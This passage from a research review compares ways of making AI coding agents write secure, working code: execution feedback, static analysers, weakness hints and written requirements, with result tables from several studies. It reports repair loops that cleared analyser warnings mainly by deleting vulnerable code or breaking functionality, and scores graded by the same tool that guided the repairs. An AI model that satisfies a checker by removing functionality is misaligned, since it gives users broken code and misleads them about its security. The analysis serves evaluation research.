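| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

The Semgrep column has three zeros because those systems are designed to reject any revision that Semgrep flags. The review column is more informative. There, the share of chains that got worse fell from 12.5% for unprotected code to 2.1% with SCAFFOLD-CEGIS. The paper's conclusion gives a larger reduction because it starts from 20.8%, which is the rate with the Semgrep rule.

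Of these results, only the row for tests bears directly on execution. Accepting revisions only when they passed the tests was associated with almost twice as much hidden degradation as accepting every revision, but the evidence is weak. The percentages match 96 chains per method, so the rise is from 12 chains to 22, and all the chains come from the same 24 programs. Adding the Semgrep rule to the test rule also brought the rate back to 12.5%, which is hard to explain if passing tests encourages a model to remove defences.

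The figures from Chen, Bian and colleagues don't support their suggestion that models treat a clean Semgrep scan as proof of safety and then attempt larger rewrites. The model added and deleted about 71,300 lines under the Semgrep rule and 72,000 with no protection. It changed only 41,000 under the test rule, so larger rewrites can't explain the result under that rule either.

The protection also lowered the task completion rate, from 100% when the model could make any change to 77.1% with the full system. Without the advice drawn from past failures, the rate was 66.2%. Refusing changes doesn't seem to account for the whole security benefit, because the test rule allowed much less rewriting and had the worst result in the review. But the researchers didn't report the model review for versions of the system with individual parts removed, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the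 anchors.

A single AI reviewer produced the 2.1% figure, and the programs were single files of at most 392 lines. Anchors can also miss a defence that a revision has disabled without removing. If `validate_user_input` were changed to accept everything, a check on the function's name and inputs would still pass, and only a test or another anchor could catch the problem. The method also protects only defences that already exist. It could stop an agent from deleting the expiry check in the photo upload example, but not from failing to write one. Missing defences were the largest group of failures that Bai and colleagues found.

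## How does execution feedback compare and combine with other aids?

Many of the vulnerabilities in agents' working code come from missing defences, and an agent can get help with those without running the code. A static analyser can check the draft, a prompt can name the likely weaknesses, or an organisation can supply its security requirements in writing. On small tasks, advice about the relevant weaknesses has done more to make working code secure than running tests the agent wrote itself. Running the code has mainly helped agents restore functionality that the advice broke. Some reported gains from these aids are misleading, however, because researchers measured security without checking whether the same code still worked.

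### Security gains from broken code

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) re-tested four methods of getting models to write secure code. Using more than 2,300 Python tasks, it tested whether the same programs worked and were secure, and counted a program as secure only if none of three static analysers flagged it. One of the methods, PromSec, resembles a repair loop. The analyser Bandit checks the code, a second model alters whatever Bandit flagged, and the original model turns the altered version into a new prompt for the next attempt. The loop ends when Bandit finds no problems.

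With GPT-3.5 on 1,140 of the tasks, PromSec raised the share of programs that passed Bandit from 75% to 85%. But the share that worked fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and the share that were both functional and secure fell from 32.2% to 24.5%. Among working programs, the secure share rose from 63% to 77% because PromSec broke more of the vulnerable programs than of the secure ones.

Dai and colleagues read 63 programs from another model, DeepSeek-Coder. The programs had originally worked but were vulnerable. After PromSec changed them, they passed the analysers but no longer worked. In 92% of them, PromSec had simply removed the vulnerable code. A different method reduced one program to its import lines and the first line of the function.

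The analysers also missed most of the flaws in a sample the researchers checked by hand. CodeQL caught two of 21 vulnerable programs. A language model caught 20 but wrongly flagged 18 of 21 safe ones. An audit by Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, also found that static analysers overstated security, by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the "secure" programs didn't work.

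A reported security gain therefore needs two checks: whether the code still works, and whether something other than the guiding tool graded it.

### Combining an analyser with execution

*Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback* (Sriram, Pandita and colleagues, 2026) combines three tools in one repair loop. GCC compiles each C or C++ program, CodeQL scans it, and KLEE performs symbolic execution, which treats the program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead down each branch. Given `if (n > 16)`, KLEE explores both outcomes and can produce a value of n for each. It can reach cases a tester wouldn't think to try, but somebody still has to write the assertions that define a failure. The model gets the messages from all three tools, along with similar repairs that succeeded before, and has up to three attempts.

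| Share of programs with | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation errors | 49.71% → 28.72% | 39.79% → 20.43% |
| Critical CodeQL findings | 58.55% → 22.19% | 36.35% → 1.45% |
| Failed KLEE checks | 19.98% → 12.18% | 60.09% → 5.72% |

The impressive security figures may overstate the improvement because CodeQL both guided the repairs and graded them. When Le and colleagues used CodeQL as feedback and graded the code with hidden tests, the joint rate rose by about seven points.

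Sriram and colleagues only partly measured whether the programs worked. They had no separate functional tests, and the KLEE checks they used instead also guided the repairs. A program had to compile before it could fail a KLEE check, so the first and third rows don't overlap. If the percentages cover all 1,720 CodeLlama programs, the share that compiled and passed KLEE rose from about 30% to 59%, so the security gain probably didn't come only from breaking code. The paper doesn't report how many programs passed all three tools, but its figures allow anything from 37% to 59% of the final programs. It also doesn't test the loop with individual tools removed, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from running the code.

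### How much should a warning explain?

In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used CodeQL both to supply the warnings and to measure the results. They asked each model to fix the Python programs it had written that CodeQL flagged. In one condition, the model received CodeQL's short description of the flaw and its position. In the other, it received GPT-4o's expanded version of the warning, which explained the cause and suggested a fix, such as restricting file operations to one folder. The table gives the share of all programs that CodeQL flagged, first on SecCodePLT (1,071 tasks) and then on SecurityEval (121 tasks).

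| Model | Before repair | After short warning | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.0% / 41.3% | 6.8% / 13.2% | 3.7% / 13.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.4% / 19.8% | 4.3% / 10.7% | 3.5% / 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 9.8% / 42.1% | 5.4% / 28.9% | 2.4% / 20.7% |

The short warning produced most of the improvement, and the explanation usually added more. For the two weaker models, part of that extra gain may come from information GPT-4o supplied about how to fix the flaw. The other five models improved slightly on SecCodePLT but showed no change on SecurityEval with either kind of feedback. Yan and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction-following, but these models had fixed some programs on SecCodePLT, so ten results of exactly zero are odd.

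The researchers didn't test whether the code still worked, so this result fails the first check as well as the second. A model that deleted the file operation would also have cleared the warning. The comparison also doesn't show whether detailed test results help more than brief ones. Liang and colleagues found no difference between structured messages and raw logs, but their structured messages stated the property the program should have, while GPT-4o's explanations suggested how to achieve it.

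### Naming the weakness before the code exists

Yan and colleagues also had each model list five weaknesses that might arise in a task, then write the code with its own list in the prompt. On SecurityEval, this cut the share of GPT-4o's programs that CodeQL flagged from 41.3% to 24.0%, but raised GPT-3.5's share from 19.8% to 37.2%.

The list helped more when it included the weakness that the task was designed to test. On SecCodePLT, GPT-4o's lists included that weakness for 765 tasks, and the share of programs with the weakness fell from 14.0% to 0.4% on those tasks. Where its lists omitted the weakness, the share fell only from 17.6% to 8.2%. On SecurityEval, GPT-3.5's lists omitted it for 70 tasks, and the share rose from 4.3% to 22.9%, so irrelevant warnings may make code less secure.

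Studies that graded code by running it have found that hints can help without breaking function. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one model reads the task and predicts likely weaknesses, a program looks up their standard descriptions and remedies, and a second model writes the code with that text in its prompt. Neither model gets feedback from a compiler, an analyser or running the code. The average joint rate on CWEval rose from 49.7% to 69.6%.

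The same researchers tested whether any security text would work as well as relevant text. On CyberNative, a benchmark that measures only security, 91.2% of programs were safe when the prompt included relevant weaknesses, compared with 44.2% when it included random ones. When the model audited and repaired its own draft, 54.9% were safe.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MACGEN*, achieved a similar gain by giving planning, security advice, coding and review to separate agents, with a syntax check as the only automatic test. Across six models, the joint rate on CWEval rose by an average of 19.6 points, while the functional rate hardly changed. They also tested SecGuide, an older method that retrieves security guidelines. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, SecGuide raised the share of compilable programs that passed the security tests from 49% to 70%, close to MACGEN's 75%, but the joint rate fell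 from 42.9% to 29.4%.

These gains of about 20 points are close to what Liang and colleagues got from supplied security tests. The tasks and models differ too much to rank the two kinds of help, but listing likely weaknesses takes much less work than producing a checked test suite.

### What running the code adds to guidance

In *SCGAgent*, Saul, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined security guidelines with execution and measured the parts separately. Their system has a model draft the code and some functional tests. The model then predicts which weaknesses might apply, and the system looks up handwritten guidelines for them, such as using `strtol` instead of `atoi` to convert text to a number. The model applies the relevant guidelines one at a time. After each change, the system runs the functional tests, none of which attempts an attack. If a test fails, the model decides whether the code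 or the test is wrong, then revises the code or writes new tests.

The researchers used the 31 C tasks in CWEval and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Security help | Response to a failing test | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No tests | 87.1% | 60.6% | 70% |
| Descriptions of weaknesses | No tests | 87.1% | 59.1% | 68% |
| Guidelines | No tests | 80.6% | 69.9% | 87% |
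| Guidelines | Always revise the code | 72.0% | 63.4% | 88% |
| Guidelines | Revise the code or replace the tests | 85.2% | 75.5% | 89% |

The full system preserved about 98% of the original functionality and raised the joint rate by 15 points, a relative increase of about 25%. CWEval's own tests graded the code, so the result passes both checks.

Nearly all of the rise in the share of secure code came from the guidelines, before any test ran. Execution instead lowered the share of working code at first, because the generated tests contained wrong file paths, faulty library calls and requirements that the task never stated, and code revised to satisfy them stopped working. The share of working code recovered once the model could replace a bad test.

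In one task, the model had to write a function that adds a user ID to a web address. Its first draft worked but accepted any ID. Following a guideline to treat all input as malicious, the model then allowed only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, which made some of the functional tests fail. The failures showed that the new defence was too strict, so the model also allowed full stops, tildes and @ signs. The final version worked and was secure.

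The method didn't work as well with other models. For GPT-4o and o4-mini, it gave joint rates 7.8 and 5.1 points lower than a one-sentence security reminder did, probably because those models wrote less reliable tests and lost over a tenth of their functional rate. It's unclear why plain descriptions of weaknesses had no effect here when Xu and colleagues' hints helped so much. Their hints included remedies, which may matter, although on CyberNative the names of the weaknesses alone worked almost as well.

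Al Mamun and Uddin's system shows the same division on CWEval. Its guidance comes from retrieved weakness records, and its repairs use tests it writes itself. Each table cell gives the functional rate, the joint rate and, in brackets, the secure share.

| Model | Request only | With weakness records | With records and test-guided repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 70.9% / 49.9% (70%) | 76.1% / 72.3% (95%) | 80.2% / 77.1% (96%) |
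| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 76.5% / 54.6% (71%) | 75.6% / 65.0% (86%) | 77.0% / 66.2% (86%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7% / 81.2% (96%) | 90.6% / 89.4% (99%) | 92.8% / 92.1% (99%) |

Between 75% and 90% of the total gain in the joint rate came before any code ran, and the repairs barely changed the secure share. The middle column also reflects a different prompt, which told the model to preserve the required behaviour, so the records may not account for all of the gain there. Guidance was also applied before test-guided repair, which might have fixed some of the easy flaws if it had come first.

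Al Mamun and Uddin also ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code on 48 of the tasks. When the prompt asked the agent to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified, 94.2% of its programs worked and 86.7% were both working and secure. For six tasks, none of the five sessions produced a program that was both. When the prompt asked for code that was both functional and secure, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 92% to 99%. However, the share of programs that worked fell to 88.8%, so the share that were both working and secure rose by only about one percentage point. With their own system, 93.3% of programs worked and the same percentage were both working and secure.

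### Written requirements and stricter code

Security guidance can also come from an organisation's rules. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested such guidance on BaxBench, whose graders attack working web backends. Software selected requirements from a security manual by matching them to the task text, without access to the benchmark's tests. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each backend in a single call and could not run it. In two other experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 worked in Claude Code. Each table cell gives the number of working programs, the number both working and secure, and the secure share, from 28 scenarios.

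| Security help | Single call, FastAPI | Agent, FastAPI | Agent, Flask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 / 17 (65%) | 23 / 16 (70%) | 24 / 18 (75%) |
| Written requirements | 21 / 18 (86%) | 18 / 15 (83%) | 19 / 16 (84%) |
| Names of the tested weaknesses | 27 / 23 (85%) | 22 / 20 (91%) | 18 / 15 (83%) |

The secure share rose in all three experiments, but the number of programs that were both working and secure rose by only one in the first and fell in the other two. By Dai and colleagues' standard, most of the apparent gain disappears. Results were more favourable on a second benchmark, DualGauge. Of 59 programs, the number that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46, and the number that passed every security test and every functional test rose from 12 to 18, though chance could explain the second increase (p = 0.109).

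In the single-call experiment, the loss of functionality came mostly from added checks, whereas PromSec lost functionality by deleting code. The model failed six tasks with the requirements that it had passed without them. In four of these, the code was stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one backend required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another rejected a login request because it contained a field that the specification didn't mention. The other two failures were ordinary bugs: a validator that rejected every valid expression, and a call to a library that wasn't installed.

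Running the code would probably have exposed both bugs. Functional tests would also have exposed the four strict programs, but the right response there is less obvious. An agent that changed the code to accept "pass1" and satisfy the test would be weakening a sensible rule, and it couldn't determine from the failure message whether the rule or the test should change.

These results are tentative. Each experiment used one model and one attempt per task, and Farinha wrote the manual and judged the causes of failure alone. The manual also had gaps. In one scenario, none of its 41 selected requirements dealt with slow text-matching patterns, and the backend remained open to attacks that exploit them. The model avoided the flaw when the prompt named it.

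Guidance may help less in existing projects. On SusVibes, naming the weakness raised the joint rate by only about three points. *RealSec-bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real repositories, found that retrieving related material improved functionality but hardly affected security, and that general security guidelines often led to code that didn't compile. An agent could use compiler errors to fix those failures, but it would need another source for the missing security knowledge.

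### Which aid suits which flaw?

No single aid covers every type of flaw, and two tools of the same kind can differ widely. Dai and colleagues found that CodeQL passed almost 99% of a set of 1,140 programs, while another analyser, Bearer, flagged 200 uses of risky cryptography in the same set. Written requirements helped especially with hostile input in Farinha's DualGauge experiment. With them, the code passed 30 of 34 path traversal tests, up from 16, and all nine log injection tests, up from none.

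The table combines such results with what each flaw does to a program's output. The row on permission checks is based mainly on reasoning, because none of these experiments isolates that flaw. The last row describes a side effect of security advice rather than a vulnerability.

| Problem | Help that needs no running | What running the code can add |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in C | Guidelines on bounds checks and safer functions | A sanitizer report, if an input triggers the error |
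| Injection and path traversal | A prompt that names the weakness, or an analyser that knows the pattern | An attack that tests the defence |
| Weak cryptography | An analyser or a written requirement | Little, unless a test checks the choice of algorithm |
| Missing permission checks | A written rule about who may do what | A forbidden request, once the rule exists |
| Slow patterns and timing leaks | A prompt that names the weakness | A time limit, or a comparison of repeated runs |
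| Valid input rejected by a new defence | A reminder to preserve required behaviour | A functional test with varied valid inputs |
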